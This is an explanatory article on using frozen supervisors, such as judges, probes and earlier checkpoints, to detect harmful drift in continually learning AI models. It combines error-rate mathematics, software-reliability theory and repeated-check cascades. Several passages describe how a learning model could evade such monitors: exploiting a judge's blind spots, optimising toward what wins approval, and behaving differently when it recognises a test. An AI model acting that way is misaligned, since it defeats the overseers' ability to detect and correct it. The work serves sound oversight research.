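# Can a Frozen Supervisor Detect Harmful Drift in a Learning Model?

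## Frozen supervisors and models that keep learning

A frozen supervisor is a fixed system that checks an AI model, called the student, for harmful changes as the student keeps learning. The supervisor is often an earlier checkpoint, or saved copy, of the student. The idea has become more important because AI systems increasingly adapt after release, so the results of a developer's pre-release tests no longer fully apply.

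*Consent-Based RL*, a forum post on AI safety, gives a small example of how a frozen supervisor can fail. A model learns to make deliveries, and a frozen copy of its original version reviews the record of each drive before the model learns from it. In one record, the vehicle runs into a box. The frozen copy sees a box and approves. The model has by then learned that there is a person in the box, so the approved record teaches it that hitting people in boxes is fine. The frozen copy applied the same standard it had on the first day, but it lacked the concept it needed to apply that standard properly.

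### Three levels of continual learning

Continual learning is learning that continues during use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies it by where the learned material is stored. Learning within a session uses the context window, the text a model reads before each answer. Information accumulates there from turn to turn and disappears when the session ends. Storage-based learning adds an external memory that the system writes to and reads in later sessions, while the model itself stays fixed. Parameter-based learning changes the weights, the numbers that hold what a model learned in training.

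Let z be the internal state of the system, including its memories and weights, and let the answer to an input x be a random draw from p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z is fixed, so the distribution of answers depends only on x, not on the user or the date. At each of the three levels z changes with experience, so the same input can later produce a different distribution of answers. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, makes a similar division, locating capability in parameters, external memory and the context window. *Angles of Attack for Continual Learning Safety* offers the three levels as one way to mark milestones in the field.

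As of November 2026, the first two levels are in wide use, in chatbots that remember earlier conversations and coding agents that keep files of notes. Weight changes during use are mostly still research. The closest to an exception is Composer, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, which adjusts all of the model's weights from live user interactions in cycles of about five hours. Cursor described this method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Composer falls outside Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition, which excludes new versions released by a provider. But because several releases are possible in a day, the difference between releasing new versions and changing weights during use is shrinking.

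A more literal case of a model changing itself provides weaker evidence. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports on work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other US universities, in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edits or made edits that broke them. The researchers want a person to approve every self-edited model.

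The level at which the student learns determines what a supervisor has to examine. If the student learns through an external memory, its weights remain identical to those the developer approved, so the test has to include the memory. A test of the model alone will find nothing wrong, however far the whole system has moved. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on learning agents, points out that this is hard to do before release, because an evaluator can invent a large memory but can hardly imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. People can at least read or delete text memories. The post's main concern is updates that nobody can read and that can carry the student arbitrarily far from the version that passed its tests.

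Harmful drift here means a change that makes the student less safe or less honest than the version first approved, and it can happen without an attacker. The same post compares a learning agent to employees whose pay depends on billable hours. Those employees can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent that learns from whatever succeeds at work could become less honest for the same reason. Drift can also spread beyond the behaviour that training rewarded. Pacchiardi and colleagues recall a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model mention goblins more often. That change was harmless, but they discuss it alongside experiments in which training on narrow misbehaviour produced misbehaviour in quite different contexts.

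### Why freeze the supervisor, and what it can do

If the supervisor learned alongside the student, from the same users and rewards, both could drift in the same direction without the supervisor detecting it. Freezing the supervisor prevents this and makes its measurements comparable over time. If the share of flagged outputs rises between March and June, the cause lies in the student or in the tasks users bring, because the supervisor hasn't changed. Even a biased supervisor may be able to detect drift, because subtracting one measurement from another cancels a constant bias.

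*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* arrives at the same design from AI control, the study of how to use models safely without having to trust them. Developers who have a monitor they trust would want to fix its weights and give it little access to the student's memories, since updating the weights or exposing the monitor to those memories would make them less sure of it. The post adds that the student must not see the monitor's scores and learn from them, or it would in effect be training to get past the monitor. The authors are unsure how hard this separation will be to maintain. One commenter on the post prefers that the agent and overseer learn together, partly so that the overseer can adapt when the agent has discovered its biases. This is a fair objection to freezing, which prevents an overseer from picking up new faults but also preserves its existing ones.

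Frozen supervisors come in several forms. A judge is a language model that rates the student's outputs. A reward model gives outputs a numerical score, usually after training on human comparisons between answers. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a trait from a model's internal activity rather than from what the model writes. The simplest form is a fixed set of tests, such as the suites that Cursor runs on each new version of Composer.

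Any of these can do three jobs. It can report drift by examining the student at intervals, with the results going to someone who may be able to pause learning or roll it back. It can approve updates, as Cursor's suites do, so that a new version ships only if it shows no significant regression. Or it can supply the training signal, so that every update pushes the student toward whatever scores well. Each job puts more pressure on the supervisor's weak points than the one before, and training against a fixed check puts enough pressure on them to need separate treatment.

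In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probes to provide a training signal. The researchers, all at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to train a student model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3-12B-IT, to stop inventing facts. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web search to label the student's claims as supported or invented, and graded its attempts to retract or correct them. The researchers then trained probes to predict those labels from the internal activity of the original Gemma. During the student's training, its outputs were run through a frozen copy of the original, and the probes read that copy's activity rather than the student's. The frozen copy also judged whether the answers were legible and on topic.

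The finished system was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model when it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the student itself becoming more truthful. The rest came from finding and correcting doubtful claims during use, with the probes still attached. The result is therefore stronger evidence that frozen probes help as part of a working system than that a student learns much from them.

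### The Consent-Based RL proposal

*Consent-Based RL* proposes using a frozen judge to give approval. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The post accepts that current language models may be roughly aligned, meaning that they roughly want what their developers intend, but raises the concern that RL will undo this because nobody can write a perfect reward for a complex task. If the reward is for fast delivery, random exploration will eventually find a route that crosses the kerb and runs over pedestrians, and training will reinforce it. The post proposes that the model see a record of such behaviour before anyone trains it to repeat it, and that it have the right to refuse.

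The developer first saves a checkpoint of the model before reinforcement learning begins. This checkpoint grades every training episode, the full record of one attempt at a task, and the developer updates the model only on episodes the checkpoint approves. Since the checkpoint never changes, its standards cannot erode over millions of episodes. The developer also saves checkpoints during training and has several of them grade the same episodes. If the original and a later checkpoint disagree about an episode, a person examines it. The developer can also look for the cause around the point in training where the disagreement began.

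The post uses the man in the box to illustrate an objection to its own scheme, which it calls ontological drift: the student acquires concepts that the original lacks. Early checkpoints approve of hitting the box because they see only a box. Late ones may approve because training has taught them that hitting the person is acceptable. The post acknowledges that comparing checkpoints reveals disagreement only if some checkpoint in between knows about the person and still objects. If the model learns the two lessons close together, there may be no such checkpoint.

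The author has two replies. One draws on shard theory, which describes a mind's values as a collection of drives that different situations activate. Smokers often still say that smoking is bad, and a student that has learned in training to hit the box might likewise still condemn doing so when asked. Its verdict would then differ from the original's, and the disagreement would bring in a human. The post reports no experiment testing this prediction.

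The other reply is to teach the judge the missing concepts. The developer would train it to predict what happens in the environment, without rewarding it for acting there, in the hope that any good predictor of the same world ends up with much the same concepts. A throwaway model would generate the training episodes, under the label "Naive_Explorer" so that the judge does not take the behaviour as its own. The idea is ingenious, but it loses part of the benefit of freezing, because further training makes the judge a new model and someone has to establish that its values have not changed.

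An episode may also look innocent and still nudge the student toward a bad personality. The author trusts language models to notice subtle cues in text, and suggests a test: ask the judge which traits an episode would reinforce, train on the episode, and check whether the prediction was right. All this would cost much more than ordinary training, but the author expects to recover the expense over time because the approved episodes can be reused to train the next generation of models.

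Commenters on the post pointed to a different weakness. One restated the scheme as ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra reward term, worth 0 if the judge approves and minus infinity if it refuses. This gives the student a constant incentive to make its output look good to the judge, though the commenter allowed that current training may not be so different. Another thought that a delivery robot has little opportunity to exploit this, since it is hard to persuade a judge by driving, but that a language model has plenty. That commenter expected Goodhart's law to apply, meaning that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. The student could then also use the judge's sensitivity to subtle signals, on which the author relies, to learn what wins approval.

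No experiment seems to have settled the question. A commenter on another post, *Fake Alignment Till You Make Alignment*, still hopes that "a more sophisticated, tested version" of the idea could work.

### Where blind spots come from

A blind spot is a class of faults that the supervisor flags no more often than it flags good outputs. Blind spots can arise in at least three ways, which need different remedies.

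Using an earlier checkpoint of the student as its supervisor risks shared errors because the two models have a common origin. If both learned the same false belief from the same data, the student will repeat it and the supervisor will judge it correct, even before any drift occurs. A supervisor with a different background might help. But a common origin can also be useful. Prasad and colleagues can run their reward probes on the trained student as well as on the original model, which they attribute to the shared starting point.

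A student can also outgrow its supervisor, as in the case of the box. The blind spot then opens during learning and can widen as the student learns more. Missing information has the same effect as a missing concept, so a monitor without access to the student's memories may fall behind even if it is equally capable. The supervisor needs more information, and replacing it with one from another model family that lacks the same information would not help.

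The remaining source is behaviour that no test covers. A suite of coding tasks will not detect that a model has begun to flatter its users, however capable the people who wrote it. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the same problem in monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers tune these monitors on the released checkpoint. As the student's reasoning changes, the monitor may miss new kinds of failure or flag inputs the student has since learned to handle properly.

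### Misses, false alarms and ground truth

Suppose a supervisor examines 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are really faulty. The counts are invented.

| What the output really is | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault of a familiar kind | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Fault that turns on a concept the supervisor lacks | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Acceptable output | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate, the share of real faults that the supervisor accepts, is 27% (27 of 100). The false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, is 5% (45 of 900). In the middle row, the supervisor flags 1 fault in 20, also 5%, so it is no more likely to flag this kind of fault than an acceptable output. This blind spot is not visible in the overall miss rate.

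Sorting outputs into rows requires ground truth, a way to tell, without relying on the supervisor, whether an output is good. The supervisor alone provides only the column totals, 118 flagged and 882 accepted. Ground truth for a computer program may come from running it. Someone can look up a factual claim, and in the delivery example someone has to open the box.

The miss rate also depends on which kinds of faults the student commits. If the student drifts until 80 of its 100 faults are unfamiliar and 20 are familiar, and the supervisor remains exactly as good at catching each kind, it catches 22 faults instead of 73 and the miss rate rises to 78%. Total flags fall from 118 to 67, which would look like an improvement in the student to anyone without ground truth.

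## What a fixed judge can measure in a changing model

A judge that makes mistakes can still detect change in a student, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high can still show that someone has gained weight. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the strongest case for relying on this. Kaplan argues that detecting drift takes less ability than grading, in response to the common worry that the student may become more capable than the judge. The evaluator only needs to know whether the same measurement gives different results for the old and new versions of the student. The judge has to understand good behaviour well enough to rate an answer, but errors that it makes equally often before and after the change should cancel when the evaluator compares the results.

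### How constant errors cancel

Let d be the share of the student's outputs that are bad. The judge flags bad outputs at a rate s, which is one minus its miss rate, and it flags good outputs at a rate f, its false-alarm rate. The reading r is the share of all outputs that it flags:

r = s·d + f(1 − d) = f + (s − f)·d

If the student's learning moves d from d₁ to d₂ while s and f stay the same, the difference between the two readings is:

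r₂ − r₁ = (s − f)·(d₂ − d₁)

Suppose the judge flags 70% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, and the share of bad outputs rises from 2% to 10%. (The numbers in this example and the next few are invented.) The reading rises from 6.3% to 11.5%. The first reading is a poor estimate of how often the student misbehaves, because it is about three times the true rate, and false alarms make up 4.9 of its 6.3 points. But the increase is clear, and its size, 5.2 points, matches the formula (0.65 times 8 points).

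Kaplan's claim that the judge's blind spots and biases cancel so long as they stay the same is slightly too strong. Let s be the share of harmful answers the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers it flags. Constant false alarms add the same amount to both readings, apart from a small effect through s − f, but constant misses shrink the measured change. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing by s − f, but estimating s − f requires ground truth. In Kaplan's own study, the judge of medical advice flagged 77% of answers known to be harmful and no correct ones, so at those rates it would understate a change by about a quarter. Without ground truth, the measured change is still a lower bound on the size of the true change, sampling error aside, provided that s and f are constant and s is larger than f, because s − f cannot be more than 1.

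If s equals f, the reading is always f, however badly the student behaves. If s is smaller than f, the reading falls as the student behaves worse. For example, a judge that scored confident wrong answers above hesitant correct ones would show a student improving as it became more confidently wrong.

### When a real change leaves no trace

The argument depends on s and f staying constant, which freezing the judge does not guarantee. The table compares the case above with three in which the error rates change. Each entry gives values before and after the student learns.

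| Invented case | Bad outputs (d) | Bad outputs flagged (s) | Good outputs flagged (f) | Reading (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates stay constant | 2% → 10% | 70% → 70% | 5% → 5% | 6.3% → 11.5% |
| New faults fall in a blind spot | 10% → 30% | 70% → 27% | 5% → 5% | 11.5% → 11.5% |
| Faults double while detection falls | 10% → 20% | 88% → 45% | 5% → 5% | 13.3% → 13.0% |
| The judge raises more false alarms | 2% → 2% | 70% → 70% | 5% → 8% | 6.3% → 9.2% |

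In the blind-spot case, the student keeps its old faults and acquires a new one, which appears in 20% of its outputs. The judge flags the new fault only 5% of the time, as often as it flags the good outputs that the fault replaces. The number of flags therefore stays the same while the share of bad outputs triples. The person in the box is an example of this kind of fault. Kaplan accepts that a comparison cannot detect a change that lies entirely within the judge's blind spots, or a change in a tendency that none of the questions test.

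When faults double while detection falls, the reading is more misleading because it suggests a slight improvement. The judge has not changed, but s falls because the student commits a different mixture of faults, as in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs. Suppose the judge catches 90% of familiar faults and 5% of unfamiliar ones. Its overall detection rate falls from 88% to 45% if unfamiliar faults grow from about 2% to about 53% of the student's total. As a share of all outputs, familiar faults then barely change, going from 9.8% to 9.4%, while unfamiliar faults, which the judge usually misses, grow from 0.2% to 10.6%.

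A change in the false-alarm rate f produces the opposite error. If the student takes up a new format or subject that the judge wrongly flags, the reading rises even though the student is no worse. This matters most when real faults are rare, because false alarms then make up most of the reading. In the last row of the table, a three-point rise in f looks much like a real increase in misbehaviour.

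Kaplan considers another limit more serious. A student that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the share of bad outputs in the test may differ from the share in ordinary use. A perfect judge would not help, since the bad outputs never reach it. Kaplan's questions did look like tests, and two judge models rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from one. Among 30 questions about self-interested behaviour, though, those that looked most like tests showed no more drift than the others. This offers some reassurance about accidental drift in the models studied but, as Kaplan acknowledges, little evidence about a student that conceals drift deliberately. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use and reading the model's internal activity, but tests neither defence against deliberate concealment.

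### Measuring shared blind spots

The 77% detection rate came from harmful answers that other researchers had published. A judge might do well on faults from an outside source and badly on those its own student commits, especially if the two models share an origin. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this gap. The article is about software security, where related AI models increasingly write code, defend it and search it for weaknesses. Its measure, the coincident-failure ratio, applies equally well to a student and a judge:

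ρ = (miss rate on the student's own faults) ÷ (miss rate on faults planted independently)

A ratio of 1 means that the judge misses the student's faults as often as planted ones. A higher ratio indicates a shared blind spot, and a ratio below 1 means that the judge misses the student's faults less often. If a judge misses 10% of planted faults and 30% of the student's own, the ratio is 3. If the student produces a fault in one output out of ten, 3% of its outputs will be undetected faults, compared with the 1% expected from testing the judge only on planted faults.

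Ghanem expects ratios above 1 when both models had similar training, because a model is unlikely to flag a pattern as wrong if it tends to produce that pattern itself. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis and reports no new experiment.

To estimate the ratio, an evaluator collects examples with known faults, some from the student and some planted independently, and matched examples without faults. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each class of fault, since a judge's mistakes could be independent of the student's on memory errors in code but overlap with them on who should have access to what. The evaluator should also repeat the measurement whenever either model changes, which is a heavy requirement for a student like Cursor's Composer that can change several times a day.

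A frozen judge's miss rate on a fixed set of planted faults stays the same, apart from random variation, so planted faults alone cannot reveal that the judge is catching a smaller share of the student's own faults. In the case where detection fell from 88% to 45%, suppose the judge misses 12% of planted faults throughout. Its miss rate on the student's own faults rises from 12% to 55%, so the ratio of that rate to the planted miss rate rises from 1 to about 4.6. To measure that increase, someone has to collect recent outputs from the student and establish which are bad without relying on the judge.

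The ratio is also easy to misread. A judge that misses 60% of both kinds of fault is a bad judge, but it still scores a perfect 1. The planted faults also need to be about as subtle as the student's, because if they are cruder, the ratio will exceed 1 even when the two models have nothing in common. Ghanem notes that the measure is only as good as its set of examples, and that an adversary who learned the set could optimise against it.

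### Why independent work fails in the same places

The ratio grew out of 1980s research on software reliability. Engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions together. If each version failed once in a thousand uses and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only once in a million. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this calculation is usually too optimistic, even when the teams work separately.

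Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all the programs that teams might write which would fail on x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that users actually supply gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. The engineers' calculation uses only (E[θ])², which is correct only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee think this is unlikely in most applications. Even rare failures are not independent if they are concentrated on certain inputs.

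Two coins might each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Seeing one coin land tails makes it more likely that the condition favours tails, and so that the other coin will land tails too. Similarly, one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail on it.

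The gap can be far larger with realistic software. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every possible program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, so failures occur only in the remaining 1%. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Two fail together with probability 0.0037, while assuming independence would give 0.0000336, about 110 times too low. The paper also describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than independence would allow, but groups of three voting by majority were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions.

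A student and its judge are a different pairing, because one produces outputs and the other checks them. What is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function:

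P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Ghanem uses this formula with θA as the chance that the student commits a fault and θB as the chance that the judge would miss it. Dividing by E[θA]·E[θB] gives the coincident-failure ratio:

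ρ = 1 + Cov(θA, θB) ÷ (E[θA]·E[θB])

Deliberately different designs can do better than independence because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the second coin in the example has its probabilities reversed, so that it lands tails with probability 0.6 when the first does so with probability 0.4, and vice versa, both land tails with probability 0.24. Each coin is as likely as before to land tails, but the two now tend to do so under different conditions.

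Human checkers provide some evidence of this. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. One group read the code and the other tested how the program behaved. In the first program, readers missed one fault only 15% of the time, while testers missed it 94% of the time. Another fault was missed by 81% of readers but only 28% of testers. By the paper's estimate, using both methods on this program would leave 17.9% of faults undetected, compared with 21.7% if the two methods missed faults independently. For the second program the figures were 19.9% and 19.4%, so there was no advantage over independence. With only eight faults in each program, the data show that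 checkers can complement one another as well as they did in the first program, but not how often they do.

In a 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warned that a very different partner can be a bad choice if it is much less reliable overall. Replacing a judge that is an earlier checkpoint of the student with a weaker judge from another model family could therefore let more faults through, even if the new judge shared fewer blind spots with the student. Both models of software failure also assume that versions do not change. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines whether versions become less diverse as debugging improves them. A student that keeps learning raises the same difficulty, since a ratio measured before an update may not hold after it.

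### Conditions for trusting the reading

A stable reading is good evidence of a stable student only if the questions and the judge together cover the faults the student might acquire. An evaluator can check this for known kinds of fault by planting examples. For unknown kinds, the best available check is to randomly sample the student's recent outputs and determine independently which are bad. The sample needs to include outputs the judge accepted, because flagged outputs alone cannot reveal what the judge misses.

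The same sample shows whether s is still well above f on the student's own faults. Comparing samples from before and after the change shows whether either rate has moved. The rarer the faults, the larger the samples need to be. If 2% of outputs are bad, a sample of 200 will contain about four faults, far too few to distinguish a detection rate of 88% from one of 45%. Collecting 100 faults would take about 5,000 outputs.

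Even with constant error rates, the evaluator needs enough questions to distinguish a real change from chance. Kaplan measures chance variation with a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice and the evaluator compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest readings typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance.

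Kaplan also cites the null test as a direct demonstration that the judge's errors cancel. The test shows this only when the student, and therefore its mixture of faults, has not changed, and even a judge that never flagged anything would pass it.

An evaluator can calculate the smallest detectable drift from the size of the noise. Kaplan defines this as the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, using a threshold that an unchanged model would cross 5% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical chance variation in the measured difference. The 5% threshold accounts for 1.96 of the 2.8, and the 80% detection rate accounts for the other 0.84. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

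With 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings, Kaplan could detect a drift as small as about 3 points in a model that began with about 95% acceptable answers. For models that began at about 85% or 63%, whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable drift was 6.5 to 11 points. If a test finds no drift, Kaplan recommends reporting how large a drift it could have missed. This limit applies only to the settings tested. One model with a limit of 3 points scored 30 points worse with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

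Detecting small changes in rare behaviour requires much larger samples. Published rates of misbehaviour are often below 1%, and Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. This is plausible because the expected counts would be 16 bad replies from one model and 36 from the other. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of 16 + 36, or 7.2, so the difference of 20 is about 2.8 standard errors. With 1,000 replies from each model, the counts would be 4 and 9, a gap that chance could easily produce.

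Those replies must also be independent. In Kaplan's data, answers to different wordings of the same question were so similar that they increased the variance of a comparison by up to a factor of three. A well-known misalignment test by Betley and colleagues has only eight questions, and asking each one hundreds of times doesn't add independent questions.

A judge's consistent mistakes can greatly increase the number of replies needed to tell two models apart. Kaplan concludes that precision comes from asking more questions and that a better judge would add little, but the study measured the judge's noise by having it score the same 600 replies twice, which reveals inconsistency and misses mistakes that the judge makes every time. If two models' true rates of bad replies are 0.4% and 0.9%, and the judge flags 70% of bad replies and 5% of good ones, it will flag 5.26% of one model's replies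 and 5.59% of the other's. Telling those rates apart takes about 76,000 independent replies per model. A judge that still caught only 70% of bad replies but never flagged a good one would need about 5,800.

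## How often to check, and what repeated checks miss

The sample sizes in the previous section apply to a single comparison between two versions of the student. A student that keeps learning needs repeated comparisons, so the evaluator also has to choose the checking interval, which is the number of updates between checks. Checking more often may help when the supervisor is unreliable, because a later check can catch drift that an earlier one missed. How much this helps depends on why the earlier check missed the drift.

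### The delay when checks are independent

Suppose the supervisor checks the student every T updates, and each check after drift begins has the same chance p of catching it, whatever happened at earlier checks. If drift is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, the next check comes T/2 updates later on average. Catching the drift takes 1/p checks on average, just as it takes two tosses on average for a coin to land heads. Each check after the first adds a full interval, so the average delay is:

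T/2 + (1/p − 1)·T = T(1/p − 1/2)

If each check has a probability p = 0.5 of catching drift, the drift goes undetected for 15 updates on average when the supervisor checks every 10 updates, and for 1.5 when it checks after every update. Frequent checks can even make up for a low detection rate. A supervisor that catches drift only 10% of the time but checks after every update detects it after 9.5 updates on average, compared with 15 for the supervisor that catches it half the time but checks every 10 updates.

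A blind spot changes this. Suppose 20% of drifts are never visible to the supervisor, and 1,000 updates remain before the developer retires the student. An invisible drift runs for all 1,000 updates, so the mean exposure with a check every 10 updates is:

0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 15 = 212 updates

Checking after every update, which means ten times as many checks, reduces this exposure by only 5%, to about 201. Halving the blind spot to 10% of drifts would instead reduce it to about 114 with no extra checks.

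These figures assume that drift continues until a check catches it, that someone then stops it immediately, and that the student's remaining lifetime is much longer than the delay. They also ignore false alarms and the resources that checks use. The most doubtful assumption is that every visible drift is equally easy to detect, so that missing a drift at one check doesn't change the chance of catching it at the next.

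### Faults that survive repeated checks

Han (2026) drops that assumption in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, which studies systems that return an answer only if a language model approves it several times in a row. The same mathematics applies to a monitor that raises an alarm after a single flag, because in both cases a fault gets through only if every check misses it.

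In Han's model, each fault has its own miss rate α, the chance that any one check accepts it. A glaring error might have an α of 0.05 and a subtle one an α of 0.95. For a given fault the checks are independent, so k checks all miss it with probability αᵏ. Averaging over the student's faults gives E[αᵏ], which for two checks is Eckhardt and Lee's formula. As in their model, this average exceeds (E[α])ᵏ, the prediction if checks were also independent across the whole mix of faults, unless all faults have the same miss rate.

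To get exact figures, Han assumes that α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean miss rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two verdicts on the same fault is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). A correlation of 0 means that all faults are equally hard to catch. A correlation of 1 means that the judge either always catches a fault or never does. The share of faults that k checks all miss is:

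E[αᵏ] = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

Each factor is the miss rate among the faults that got past all the earlier checks. When the mean miss rate and the correlation are both 0.3, a is 0.7 and b is about 1.63. The table shows what happens to 10,000 faults over five checks.

| Check | Miss rate among remaining faults | Faults still undetected | Undetected if checks were independent |
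|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 51% | 1,530 | 900 |
| 3 | 62% | 953 | 270 |
| 4 | 69% | 661 | 81 |
| 5 | 74% | 491 | 24 |

Five checks miss 4.9% of faults, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. The judge is as good at the fifth check as at the first, but the first check removes mostly easy faults and leaves those the judge tends to accept. Ten checks still miss 1.8%. If the checks were independent, each one would cut the number of undetected faults by 70%, but in Han's model, cutting it by about that much eventually requires doubling the number of checks.

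Some faults may have a miss rate of exactly 100%. If they make up 10% of all faults, no number of checks can catch more than 90%. Han calls this limit a blind-spot ceiling, and the invisible drifts in the exposure example are an extreme case of it. A ceiling is hard to recognise from a few verdicts. Han simulated one judge that always missed 10% of faults and another that missed each of those same faults with probability 0.97 per check. Only the first has a ceiling, but the two sets of data looked nearly identical with five verdicts per fault, and it took 50 to tell them apart. The difference hardly matters to an evaluator who can run only five checks, because a fault with a 97% miss rate has an 86% chance of escaping all of them.

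Unequal visibility also lengthens the average delay, because a few drifts that are very hard to catch raise the average of 1/p, the expected number of checks needed to catch a drift. If a judge catches 70% of drifts at each check and checks every 10 updates, the average delay is 9.3 updates when all drifts are equally visible. With Han's distribution and a correlation of 0.3, it is 16 updates. At a correlation of 0.5, it is infinite because so many drifts are almost invisible, although every drift would eventually be caught.

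An evaluator can estimate the correlation by having the judge rate each of a set of known faults twice. Let m₁ be the share that a single verdict misses and m₂ the share that both miss:

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) ÷ (m₁(1 − m₁))

If each of two verdicts on the same fault misses 30% of the time, and both miss 15.3% of the time, the correlation between their misses is 0.3. The faults must be the student's own, as with the coincident-failure ratio. In Han's simulation with 4,000 faults and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per fault gave an estimate of 0.27. All of the paper's tests used synthetic data, and Han knew of no measurement of this correlation for a real pair of models.

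*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad mathematics that accepts a proof only if it passes all 16 checks, eight by each of two checkpoints of a Nemotron model. Two of the 25 proofs that passed were wrong. Adding eight checks by a third, more lenient checkpoint removed two proofs, both of them correct. The paper attributes the system's precision to each of the two stricter checkpoints catching errors the other missed, so the benefit came from a second checker with different weaknesses.

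Extra checks can also make the accepted outputs worse, because judges reject good outputs too. In one of Han's examples, half of all outputs are good, and a check accepts 67% of good outputs and 30% of faulty ones on average. Of the outputs that pass one check, 69% are good. This share rises to 79% for outputs that pass five checks, then falls to 62% for those that pass 20. It falls because some faulty outputs pass nearly every time, while few good ones do. Only about 1% of good outputs pass all 20 checks. Asking the frozen checkpoint in *Consent-Based RL* repeatedly would therefore not safely make up for its mistakes.

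### When the student keeps changing

Han's model describes repeated checks of a fixed answer. A learning student gives new answers at each check, so the checks are somewhat less dependent on each other. A judge that missed a fault because of how the answer was worded may catch it when the student words it differently. But if the fault comes from a concept that the judge lacks, as with the person in the box, the judge is likely to accept the new answers too. For a learning student, α is therefore better treated as a property of the drift than of any single answer.

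α can also change as the student learns. (The numbers in the next examples are invented, and each check compares the student with a version from before the drift began.) Growing drift may become easier to see. If the chance of catching it is 10% at the first check, 20% at the second and so on, five checks miss only 15% of drifts, compared with 59% if the chance had stayed at 10%. The tenth check catches any that remain. Repeated checks work well here, although the student gets worse while the evaluator waits.

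The student may instead become harder to judge, for example because it learns what the judge approves of or moves into subjects the judge understands less well. Suppose the chance of catching the drift is 50% at the first check, 25% at the second, 12.5% at the third, and continues to halve. The first three checks catch 67% of drifts. All later checks combined catch only another 4%, and the remaining 29% are never caught, even though they were detectable at the start. In general, independent checks are certain to catch a drift eventually only if their chances of doing so add up to infinity, and here they add up to 1.

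In this case early checks are the most useful, and checking more often can help a great deal. If the chance of detection halves every 10 updates, a check every 10 updates, starting as soon as the drift begins, leaves the same 29% undetected. Checking after every update would leave fewer than 1 in 1,000 undetected if the checks were independent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a judge that has just accepted some behaviour is likely to accept nearly the same behaviour one update later. This is still the strongest argument for frequent checks. Measuring how miss rates change in practice would require experiments in which a fixed judge evaluates a model during training.

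### Simulations of dependent checks

In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated several ways repeated checks can depend on one another. They generated five verdicts on each of 512 items with known correct verdicts, and compared a majority vote with a single verdict. A majority vote is more forgiving than Han's rule, under which a single rejection is enough. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two classes of item, so that a judge could not score well by always giving the same verdict.

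The majority vote improved accuracy by about 11 points when each verdict had an independent 35% chance of being wrong. It reduced accuracy by about 12 points when the chance was 65%, because voting makes the wrong result more likely when each verdict is usually wrong.

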